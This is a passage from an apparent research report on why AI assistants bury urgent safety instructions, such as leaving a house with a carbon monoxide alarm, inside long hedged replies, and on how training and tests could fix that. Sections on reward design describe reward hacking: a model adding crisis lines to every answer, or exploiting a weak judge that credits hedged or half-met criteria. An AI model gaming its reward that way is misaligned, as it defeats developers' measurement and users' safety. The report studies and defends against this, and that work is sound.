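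Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading AI models compare medical answers from before and after this training. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual accuracy.

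In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the usual rubric reward to recall, because it measures how much of the wanted content an answer contains and ignores any unwanted content. When they also rewarded a model for leaving out unnecessary or false sentences, its answers became 2.6 times shorter and covered about as many rubric items.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, and that a developer could raise scores by lengthening answers without making a model more useful. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The deduction is 0.20 points for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. A rubric limited to what matters most may reward length much less, although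 models already score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus and have little left to gain.

Experiments support this cause well, since several teams have found that rubric training makes answers longer and worse by other measures. But they worked mainly with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much those companies' training relies on simple sums of points. The effect also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training improved creative and professional writing.

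### Where the hedges come from

Preference training explains hedging less well, because both raters and preference models often score hedged replies lower. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the answers people rejected contained more uncertain wording than the ones they chose. It also found that preference-trained models used more confident expressions than uncertain ones, while models without that training did the reverse.

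Newer preference models also favor answers without hedges. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, five preference models became 22.6% less accurate on average at picking them over wrong ones. When both answers were wrong, all five preferred the one without the hedge.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found evidence of the opposite in a dataset where an AI model had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be" and "could be", as the rejected answers.

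The kind of hedge may explain the difference. "I'm not entirely sure" admits ignorance, while "appears to be" can sound careful and may accurately describe a blurry picture. "This could be carbon monoxide", in the earlier example, is like the second kind. None of these studies tested hedged advice such as "you might consider stepping outside", the kind of hedge that matters most in a crisis reply. Preference training might encourage it because it sounds polite, or discourage it because it sounds unsure.

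A more direct cause is that a company may ask for tentative advice. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the compliant reply about a gas leak says "you might consider leaving." A model trained to follow that example would hedge regardless of what raters preferred.

### Avoiding blame

Companies have an obvious motive for such guidance. If an assistant firmly tells someone to do something and they get hurt, the company may face a lawsuit or bad press. A caveat lets the company say that the assistant only made a suggestion and advised the person to get professional help.

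This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. No company has published figures on how legal advice changed its models' wording, and one trend goes against the simplest version of it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. Explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not qualified to give medical advice, appeared in 26.3% of answers from the single 2022 model but in only 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

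Disclaimers were also rare in answers about emergencies, where concern about legal liability would presumably be greatest. Across all the years, 4.8% of these answers had a disclaimer, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health.

Companies may have moved their caution elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, and they tested models through developer access, which leaves out the "AI can make mistakes" notice in chat apps. A model could also drop the disclaimer and still write "if you feel it is needed". Still, the findings show that developers can remove a common type of caveat almost entirely, so any legal pressure to keep it can't have been overwhelming.

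Legal risk could also encourage shorter, more direct replies. A company would have trouble defending itself in court if its assistant had put the advice to leave a gas-filled house deep in a long reply. How much this risk affects what companies require of their models is unknown.

### Raters have no alarm going off

A preference model that predicted raters' choices perfectly could still be a poor guide for crisis replies, because raters read in very different conditions from someone in danger.

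Bharadwaj and colleagues had the rewritten answers judged by fluent English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each task paid a dollar and took three or four minutes. The instructions told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, and to justify their choices in detail. These instructions are sensible for careful research, but they lead participants to finish both answers and look for things to comment on. A 210-word lead-in takes these readers less than a minute of paid time and doesn't delay anything they need.

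Raters probably also favor longer replies because they see two answers side by side. If one explains the end-of-life signal and the other doesn't, the rater can see the omission. A user who receives only the short carbon monoxide reply probably wouldn't miss the explanation.

Raters' choices can also be unstable when two answers are close. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Two crisis replies with the same sentences in a different order might well fall into the second group. If so, the comparisons would give the preference model little reliable information about order, while a steady preference for thoroughness in other conversations would still train it to reward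 length.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators sometimes give ratings just to complete the task, and that they interpret words such as "helpful" differently. In a crisis, "helpful" could mean the reply that explains the most or the one that gets the person out of the house.

Crisis messages are also a small share of what people send to assistants, so raters presumably see few of them. A preference model that learns to favour thorough answers to questions about homework and cooking may also favour them when a user reports an alarm. This would fit the finding that leading models write about as much in a crisis as small models write to people who are mostly well, but it is only an inference. No published study seems to have asked calm raters and distressed users to judge the same crisis replies, so nobody knows how far their preferences differ. The two groups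 might agree more than this argument suggests, because a rater can imagine being frightened and may recognise "go outside now" as the better opening.

### What length doesn't explain

Raters often have a good reason to prefer the longer answer. In *Judging the Judges*, all five AI judges chose complete answers over versions that had been cut short in 88% to 100% of cases. Two of them also marked down answers that had only gained filler. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two methods of removing the influence of length made preference models less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the error rate more than doubled. Some of what looks like length bias is therefore a preference for content. In a crisis reply, the warning not to go back inside is worth the extra length, even if a paragraph on furnace servicing isn't.

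Modern training can also produce shorter replies. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers reconsider any instructions to "be concise". Among OpenAI's earlier Instant models, the average answer to HealthBench questions fell from 2,208 characters for GPT-5.1 to 1,724 for GPT-5.3, while the length-adjusted score stayed at 49.6. GPT-5.5's answers were longer than GPT-5.3's, at 1,922 characters, and its adjusted score was 51.4. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 (50.9 and 50.8) with 13% less text.

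The leading models in DistressBench differed even more. The longest median reply was nearly seven times the length of the shortest, and both came from models made by Meta. Most large developers use some form of preference training, so that alone can't explain the difference. The details must matter, such as who rates the answers, what instructions the raters get and whether longer answers lose points. Companies publish little about these choices, so it is hard to tell which ones explain the way a particular model replies.

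Shorter replies don't necessarily include the right sentence or put it first. The model with the shortest replies in DistressBench was also very poor at recognising a crisis. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of the rubric-trained model that wrote 42% less scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, barely above the wordier version's 26.0. The reward still gave the model as much credit for a minor tip as for the decision that mattered.

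## How can a model be trained to put the critical element first?

A developer who wants "go outside" in the first line of a reply has to specify order as well as brevity, because a shorter reply can still put it later. Methods range from a written instruction to a purpose-built reward. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to put the critical element earlier in crisis replies, so the evidence for each method comes from related problems.

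### System instructions

A system instruction is text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It leaves the model itself unchanged, which makes it the cheapest method to try and the easiest to undo. One for crisis replies might read:

> If the user may be in immediate danger, open with the one action that protects them most, phrased as a command. Give the reason in the same sentence or the next.

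Companies already adjust a model's style through its system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Instructions can also change the length of replies to people in crisis. GPT-4o's replies to posts on r/SuicideWatch grew longer when Shimgekar and colleagues described supportive replies in the prompt. The aim here is shorter replies, and the researchers didn't measure where information appeared in the reply, but the result suggests that the prompt's wording matters.

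An instruction to "be concise" would probably work less well than the one above, because it leaves the model to choose what to cut. The model may also follow any instruction less reliably as a chat goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that even trained safeguards can weaken over a long exchange, so that ChatGPT might give a hotline at the first mention of suicide and a harmful answer many messages later. A company that builds its own app on the model also writes its own system instruction, so one written for ChatGPT doesn't protect that app's users.

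### Fine-tuning on rewritten replies

Fine-tuning changes the model. Writers take its replies to a few thousand crisis messages, move the critical element to the top and cut whatever distracts from it. The developer then trains the model to predict each word of the rewritten reply from the user's message and the words before it. After enough examples, the model will likely open its reply to a message about an alarm with something like "Go outside now".

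The best sign that this could work comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study in which rewarding a model for its total rubric points made its medical answers worse. A model trained to imitate the example answers released with those rubrics scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 before training and 26.0 after training on the points. Few of the questions would have been emergencies, though, and the score didn't measure the order of information separately.

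OpenAI has used expert-written replies for actual crisis conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the expert-written replies from that of other differences between the models, and it reports nothing about reply length.

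A fine-tuned model copies the form of its examples as well as their content. If clinicians write example replies with 350 caring words and the phone number near the end, the model will learn to do that too. Examples about gas leaks and suicidal thoughts may also fail to teach it what to put first when someone writes from a car that is filling with water.

### Pairs that differ only in order

Preference training can target order more directly. The developer copies the long carbon monoxide reply and, in the copy, moves the instruction to go outside from word 211 to the top. Both versions contain the same sentences and are 300 words long. The developer marks the reordered version as better and adds the pair to the preference model's training data.

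The two versions are equally long, so any bonus for length cancels out, and the preference model can only predict which version was marked as better by giving some weight to order. The developer decides in advance which version is better, so the method also doesn't rely on calm raters to imagine being alarmed.

"If you continue to feel unwell, you might consider stepping outside" is a poor first sentence, so a second set of pairs should keep the instruction in the same position and change only its wording, to "go outside now". A third set should use ordinary messages, where the better reply doesn't open with a command. Without this third set, the preference model could learn to give a high score to any reply that starts with a command.

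In the closest published result, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their preference models on pairs that isolated a single trait, and disagreement with the human majority fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Order wasn't one of the traits, and none of the questions came from people in crisis.

### Taking length out of the score

*ODIN* (2024) changes how the preference model produces its score. The model has two outputs, or "heads", instead of one, and both use the same internal representation of an answer:

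1. Both heads learn together from people's choices.
2. Training pushes one head to track the answer's length, and the other to have no correlation with length.
3. The developer throws away the length head and trains the assistant on the other one alone.

This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the assistants trained on the remaining score were significantly better.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists simpler remedies, such as balancing the data so that longer answers don't win more often, or subtracting a penalty for length. A later method fits a curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts the curve from each score. Fein and colleagues instead intervene inside the preference model. They argue that length should make no difference between equally correct answers, which is a narrower aim than making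 scores ignore length altogether.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when length no longer raises a model's reward, training pushes the model towards whatever else does, which might be lists or a confident tone. A correction fitted to a large pool of answers can also work on average but fail on the few highest-scoring answers, which are the ones training favours. Side effects have also appeared in practice. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags less than a week after the version's release.

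For crisis replies, the bigger limitation is that none of these methods affects order. Removing length bias reduces the model's incentive to write long replies, but a long reply gets the same correction whether "go outside" is its first sentence or its fifteenth.

### Rubrics that reward order

A developer who trains a model against a rubric can add criteria that explicitly reward order. In the version Mahmoud and colleagues describe, an AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The reply also earns points for avoiding listed faults, and the reward is the share of all available points that it earns. A crisis rubric could include the criterion "tells the user within the first 20 words to leave" and list "makes leaving sound optional" as a fault.

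Once a judge has identified the sentence, software can check the first of these more reliably than the judge can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed checks where possible and a judge for the remaining criteria, showing the judge only the context needed for each one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that giving the critical element far more points than anything else may not be enough. Reweighting the paper's medical rubric left the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria at 25.3, about where it was before. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

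It did help to rewrite the separate criteria as a few protocols and have the judge assess each one as a whole. With the same limit on length, answers from this training beat answers from ordinary rubric training in 83% of medical comparisons and 79% of scientific ones, excluding ties. A crisis rubric could treat going outside, calling for help and staying out as a single criterion, so that furnace advice can't make up for a missing step. In science, joining the original criteria without rewriting them helped much less, because it overburdened the judge. Overburdening should be less of a problem in an emergency, where the required actions are few and simple.

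Nobody has reported the effect of these protocols on order, and the tests covered medicine, science and dialogue in general rather than crises.

### A worked reward

The following formula is a teaching example, and its numbers have no experimental basis. It applies only when the system detects a crisis:

Reward = rubric score − 0.01 × (words of lead-in) − 0.005 × (words beyond 100)

Suppose the long carbon monoxide reply scores 8 points on the rubric, because it covers more, and the short one scores 6. The long reply then loses 2.1 points for its 210 words of lead-in and 1.0 for the 200 words over the limit.

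| Reply | Rubric score | Lead-in | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 8 | 210 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Short reply | 6 | 0 | 61 | 6.0 |
| Long reply, instruction moved to the top | 8 | 0 | 300 | 7.0 |
| The same, cut to 100 words and losing half a point | 7.5 | 0 | 100 | 7.5 |

The short reply is better than the original long one, but moving one sentence to the top of the long reply makes it better than both. Cutting the reordered reply to 100 words then saves another point, so the cut is worthwhile if the lost content is worth less than a point.

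With these penalties, a word lowers the reward more if it comes before the instruction than after it. If the rubric gives a set of sentences the same score in any order, the reward is therefore highest when the instruction comes first. That order suits the alarm example, but the penalties would also push the assistant to put 988 before "I'm sorry it has got this bad" in a reply to someone suicidal. Moving a 13-word acknowledgement after the number would gain only 0.13 points, but training can turn small gains into habits. A developer who wants to keep the acknowledgement first could exempt the first 20 words from the penalties. OpenAI's model reply to a suicidal user, which has 77 words before the crisis line, would still lose 0.57 points.

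The formula also needs a rule for replies that never give the instruction. They have no lead-in to measure, so a poorly written program might record a length of zero and reward the omission. Giving such replies no points would prevent this.

### How a model could game it

A model trained on this reward might start putting a crisis line before every answer, because the penalties apply only to crises. It would lose many points for omitting a phone number in a crisis but none for adding one to a reply about homework. To prevent this, developers can also train on ordinary messages, including sad or medical ones, and deduct points for unnecessary referrals. The rubric also has to name the right first action for each message. A reply to the carbon monoxide message that opens with "Call 911" would have no lead-in by a crude count, but it may keep someone indoors while they make the call.

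The reward could also train the model to give correct instructions that people don't believe, such as a bare "Go outside now" to someone who blames the battery. If no criterion rewards giving a reason, the model gains nothing by including one. The rubric should therefore require the reason in the first two sentences. The 20 free words leave room to put it before the instruction when that reads better.

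If the detector misses a crisis, the penalties don't apply, so the model may keep its old habits for indirect messages, which are the hardest to recognise. If the detector mistakes an ordinary message for a crisis, the model learns to be curt with someone who wanted a full explanation. The developer can avoid most of these errors during training by having clinicians and emergency specialists label the messages by hand, including many ambiguous ones, instead of relying on an automatic detector. Experts will still sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's work, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

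The judge that scores replies is probably the weakest part of the training. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. In about a fifth, the reply was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. A judge like that could count "some people find that stepping outside helps" as an instruction to leave.

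The problem gets worse as the model learns what the judge will accept. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge for medical answers, the share of newly earned credit that the stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The first safeguard is therefore a better judge. The second is to have the judge check each required action separately and quote the sentence that tells the user to leave. Software can then require every action to be present and count the words before the quoted sentence.

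A model can also score easily by adding standard caveats. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user "to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". That advice would be dangerous for the person with the alarm, because it tells them to wait.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a fixed list of criteria harder to exploit by leaving some out at random at each training step. All the replies the model tries out for a given message are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. In a crisis rubric, the criterion for the critical element should always stay in, or the model would sometimes earn full marks for replies that lack that element.

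The developer also needs to know when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker judge, the model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, but the training reward showed no sign of a problem. Regular checks with a judge not used in training would catch this decline.

### A notice supplied by the product

Training makes a good opening more likely but can't guarantee it. A product can guarantee the position of a message without training the model, by displaying a fixed notice, such as a crisis banner, when a detector flags a crisis. Experts can approve the notice's exact wording in advance.

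The guarantee holds only if the detector catches the crisis, and crisis banners have so far appeared inconsistently. Crises are hard to detect partly because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would, in 10,000 messages, flag four or five correctly and about 100 by mistake, so roughly 96% of the notices would be false alarms.

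An unneeded notice does little harm on its own because the user still gets a full reply below it, though people may learn to ignore notices that appear too often. Replacing the reply with a notice would be much worse with the same errors, because 100 people would lose their answer for every four or five who needed help.

A more careful detector checks the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across messages and giving it short notes about serious risks from earlier chats. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on OpenAI's hardest internal tests. This approach should help with messages that look harmless alone, whether the result is a notice or a better reply.

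Training has an advantage over prewritten notices in emergencies that nobody planned for, because a developer would need a separate detector and notice for each danger. A model that has learned in general to start with the most protective action might also do so when someone's car is filling with water.

The detector and the model work best together if they fail on different messages. If each misses 10% of crises and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. In practice the overlap will be larger, because the model will often miss the same indirect messages that the detector does.

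### What developers have published

OpenAI has published the most about how its models should respond in a crisis. *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT should acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, with 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* says that the company writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, and uses them to teach and grade the model. Graded against these guides, the updated GPT-5 complied in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Neither document gives a target for length or for how early the referral should come.

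One of the sample replies in the second document suggests that order was not a priority. It answers a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply is 370 words long and doesn't mention 988 until after the first 306. The user hasn't mentioned suicide, so the most useful part may be the grounding exercises, which direct attention to what the person can see and touch, but those start only after 130 words.

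OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec generally tells models to answer a question directly before explaining the answer. However, this rule is a "guideline", the lowest of the document's five levels of authority. The section on imminent physical danger has the highest level, so it takes precedence when the two conflict. It tells the model to include a disclaimer and avoid being "prescriptive about the solution", which fits the tentative sample reply about the gas leak. The Model Spec also calls for longer answers on subjects that need "nuance or sensitivity", as a suicidal crisis clearly does.

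Later changes have moved towards brevity in ordinary conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant was "more reliably placing the most important info upfront" in answers to how-to questions and requests for advice. For updates in March and May, it promised fewer unnecessary caveats and fewer overly long replies. The February note comes closest of these documents to naming order as a goal. A person asking about an alarm might benefit from that change, but OpenAI doesn't mention crises or report a measurement. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions to the Model Spec don't mention the length or order of crisis replies. The December revision concerned teenagers, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says the models should urge those at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

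Anthropic and Google appear to rely more on product features. Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared company policies as of February 2026, report that Anthropic uses a suicide and self-harm classifier to trigger a crisis banner in Claude. They also highlight automated tests for sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts, from Anthropic's December 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing. They summarize Google's policy for Gemini as redirecting to crisis results instead of continuing the conversation when a message very probably concerns self-harm.

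Saltz and Leibowicz list no target for the length or order of the model's own text at Google or OpenAI. Google's policy in effect fixes both, because the user sees only the crisis results. But this ends the exchange, which OpenAI's guidance forbids, and prevents the model from asking what is stopping the person from calling.

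## How can one test whether the critical element gets through?

A company that set a target for the order or length of its crisis replies would have to check whether its models met the target and whether meeting it helped people. A test can be used to check whether a reply contains the critical element, how easily a reader could find it, or whether people act on it. Existing tests mostly check whether the element is present. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how the order or length of an assistant's reply changes what people do in an emergency.

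### Is the instruction there?

OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations, is the largest test that includes emergencies of all kinds. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The AI model GPT-4.1 marks each one as met or not met, and the points add up to a score.

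HealthBench has 482 conversations about emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 453 that a majority of physicians had put in the same category. These were 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases, in which the need for emergency care depends on something the user hasn't said. A good reply may well contain an "if" in the conditional cases, which make up 40% of the conversations used, so a test that took points off for every conditional statement would lower the scores of good replies.

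The kind of condition attached to a referral matters more. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, does not count "if it doesn't get better, then go" as a referral when the patient needs to be seen in person. The long carbon monoxide reply, which includes "If you continue to feel unwell", would fail by that standard.

You et al. asked five models to sort the conversations into the three categories, and they recognised 94% to 99% of the emergencies. That is reassuring about recognition, but the models only chose labels, and a model that labels a conversation correctly can still write a 210-word reply about batteries.

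Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a HealthBench criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Disagreement was about twice as common when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (28.0%) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). GPT-4.1's judgements match physicians' judgements about as well as physicians' judgements match each other. Its macro F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, is 0.71, while physicians' scores range from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme.

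Some HealthBench criteria concern order, length and clarity. *Hulu-Med* (2025), a paper on a medical AI model, reprints the criteria for a case involving an unresponsive person. One is met if the reply begins with advice to contact emergency services, and another if key actions are in bold. A third requires a clear referral "in the first few sentences" and a reply that is not "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect".

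That third criterion comes closest among these tests to addressing buried instructions, but it also requires the reply to be medically sound, unlikely to do harm and free of alarmism, so a reply can fail it for reasons other than a buried instruction. And because HealthBench adds up points, a reply can miss the points for an early referral and make up for them with other content. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by flagging safety-critical errors separately, so that good marks elsewhere can't cancel them.

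OpenAI's adjustment for answers above or below 2,000 characters doesn't solve the problem either. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the rate for HealthBench Professional, one version of the test, as 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters. At that rate, the short carbon monoxide reply, with about 320 characters, would gain 4.9 points. The long one, with roughly 1,800, would still gain 0.6, because the adjustment is meant for much longer answers. Moving "go outside" to the top wouldn't change the adjustment. Short answers also tend to lose far more points than the adjustment adds. In *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000.

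### Tests for mental health crises

VERA-MH, from the US mental health company Spring Health, tests whole conversations about suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

1. One AI model plays a user, following one of 100 profiles. Clinicians set the risk level to high, medium or low in 30 profiles each, and to none in the other ten.
2. The chatbot under test talks with this simulated user for up to 30 turns.
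3. A second model judges the conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures.
4. The answers produce a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI.

The ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm", with a fourth for conversations where the dimension isn't relevant. The judge is given only the text, so a crisis banner doesn't count toward the rating.

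Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the test against six Spring Health clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. That is good for a subject with no settled standards, although all six clinicians work for the company that built it. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In practice rounds, they were less consistent about chatbots whose replies were longer and covered more, so longer replies seem harder to grade as well as harder to use.

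The rubric covers clarity but treats it as minor. A chatbot that gives no specific crisis line when one is needed gets the worst rating for guiding the user to care. One that offers resources in an "overwhelming, nondigestible" way gets the middle rating, defined as having little potential for harm. But if a distressed reader never finds the number in that reply, the result is the same as if the chatbot had left it out.

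*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to 2,046 single messages from public mental health datasets. A model labelled 60% of the messages as no crisis and sorted the rest into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or drug withdrawal. Five models answered each message three times. GPT-4o-mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a description of each score written by a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience. Its scores were within one point of the experts' scores 84% of the time, and two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since it counts a 3 and a 4 as agreement.

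Under the descriptions, replies earn higher scores for compassion, a check for immediate danger, local crisis lines and follow-up, but not for order or brevity. Clarity is mentioned only for messages that show no crisis. DeepSeek's model averaged 4.9 out of 5 even though the researchers found that it often gave long, factual explanations with little warmth.

| Test | Agreement with experts | Criteria on order | Criteria on length or clarity |
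|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 of 0.71 (physicians with each other: 0.57 to 0.73) | Yes, in some emergency cases | Yes, in some emergency cases |
| VERA-MH | 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus (clinicians with each other: 0.77) | None in the published overview | Overwhelming resources lower the rating by one level |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Within one point 84% of the time (experts with each other: 95%) | None | Clarity only, and only for messages that show no crisis |

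### How easy is it to find?

Other tests come closer to measuring prominence, but they rely on a judge's impression. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) fails a health assistant whose replies are so wordy that they obscure key information or so brief that they seem dismissive. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) assesses whether a reply mainly tries to move the user towards outside help or only mentions a resource in passing.

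Raters' impressions can catch a reply that has the number in the right place but treats it as a formality. However, raters will differ on what counts as too wordy. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones. A developer can avoid much of this disagreement by having a specialist write down the critical element before seeing any replies, having two people or a reliable model mark where it appears, and leaving the rest to software. Lead-in length and relative position (the lead-in as a share of the whole reply) show where the critical element is. Two other measures would cover most of what else matters. The first is competing instructions, which would delay the critical element if the reader followed them first. If the critical element is to leave, "press the test button" is a competing instruction,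 but "Call 911 once you are out" is not, because it comes after leaving. The second is the Coleman–Liau reading grade of the sentence that contains the critical element.

The Coleman–Liau formula for reading grade is 0.0588L − 0.296S − 15.8, where L and S are the numbers of letters and sentences per 100 words. "Go outside now and take everyone in the home with you" has 43 letters in 11 words, so L is 391, S is 9.1 and the grade is 4.5. The formula is meant for longer passages, so its grade for one sentence is only a rough guide.

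| Measure | Short carbon monoxide reply | Long carbon monoxide reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in length | 0 words | 210 words |
| Relative position | 0% | 70% |
| Reading grade of the sentence with the instruction | 4.5 | 11.2 |

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* gives no credit for merely naming several possible routes to care, a rule that fits the count of competing instructions. A reply that suggested a family doctor, a pharmacist, a helpline and an ambulance wouldn't pass just because one of them was right.

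Relative position, which Benson and colleagues used for helplines, is misleading when replies differ in length, because the halfway point comes after 30 words in a 60-word reply and after 400 in an 800-word one. A developer could also improve the figure by making a reply worse. Adding 200 words about furnaces to the end of the long carbon monoxide reply would lower its relative position from 70% to 42%, while cutting everything after the instruction would raise it to about 89%. In both cases, the reader would still have to get through 210 words before the instruction. A test should therefore report lead-in length as its main figure and use relative position only to compare replies of similar length.

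For physical emergencies, one can compare replies with the reference answers in *HandsOnAid* (2026), which tests an offline first-aid assistant on 41 questions. A medical professional checked these answers against resuscitation guidelines. They start with the action to take and average 54 words, slightly fewer than the short carbon monoxide reply.

None of these measures accounts for bold type, line breaks or what fits on a phone screen without scrolling. A simple check is to show people the reply on a phone for ten seconds, take the phone away and ask what they were told to do.

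### An experiment on what people do

Testing whether length, position or hedging changes people's actions means varying each one separately. In the following proposal, every participant imagines that their carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and their head hurts, and sends the question about the battery. Every reply contains the sentence "Go outside now and take everyone in the home with you", word for word. Three other things vary:

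| Factor | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 words | 300 words |
| Lead-in | None | 60 words |
| Sentence after the instruction | "This is necessary, so call 911 as soon as you are outside." | "This may not be necessary, but you could call 911 from outside." |

The three factors give eight replies (2 × 2 × 2), and each participant sees one at random. The lead-in is 60 words in both the 100-word and the 300-word reply, and the extra 200 words always come after the instruction, so a longer reply doesn't push the instruction later. Both versions of the last sentence are 12 words long, so the hedge doesn't add length.

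Keeping the critical sentence identical limits the test, because the hedge has to go next to the instruction and may be weaker than "you might consider stepping outside". A 60-word lead-in is also short by current standards. Two more replies could address these limits, one with the hedge inside the instruction and one with 210 words before the instruction.

The main outcome is the first action people choose. When they are ready to act, they press a button, the reply disappears, and they type what they would do first. Graders who don't know which reply each person saw then sort the answers. People type their answers because a list containing "go outside" would remind them of what they had missed, although a list would be easier to score.

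The second outcome is how long participants take to press the button after the reply appears. This matters because someone who reads all 300 words before leaving has spent about 75 seconds indoors, even if they choose correctly. The third outcome is unaided recall. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, participants write down every instruction they remember from the reply, including the one to stay outside until the crew says it is safe.

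### How many people it would take

Suppose 60% of people who see one version choose to go outside, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70% with another. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7:

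n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

Each comparison therefore needs about 353 people per group, or 706 in total. The same 706 people are enough to test all three factors, because half of them see a long reply, half see a lead-in and half see a hedge. Only about 88 people need to see each of the eight replies.

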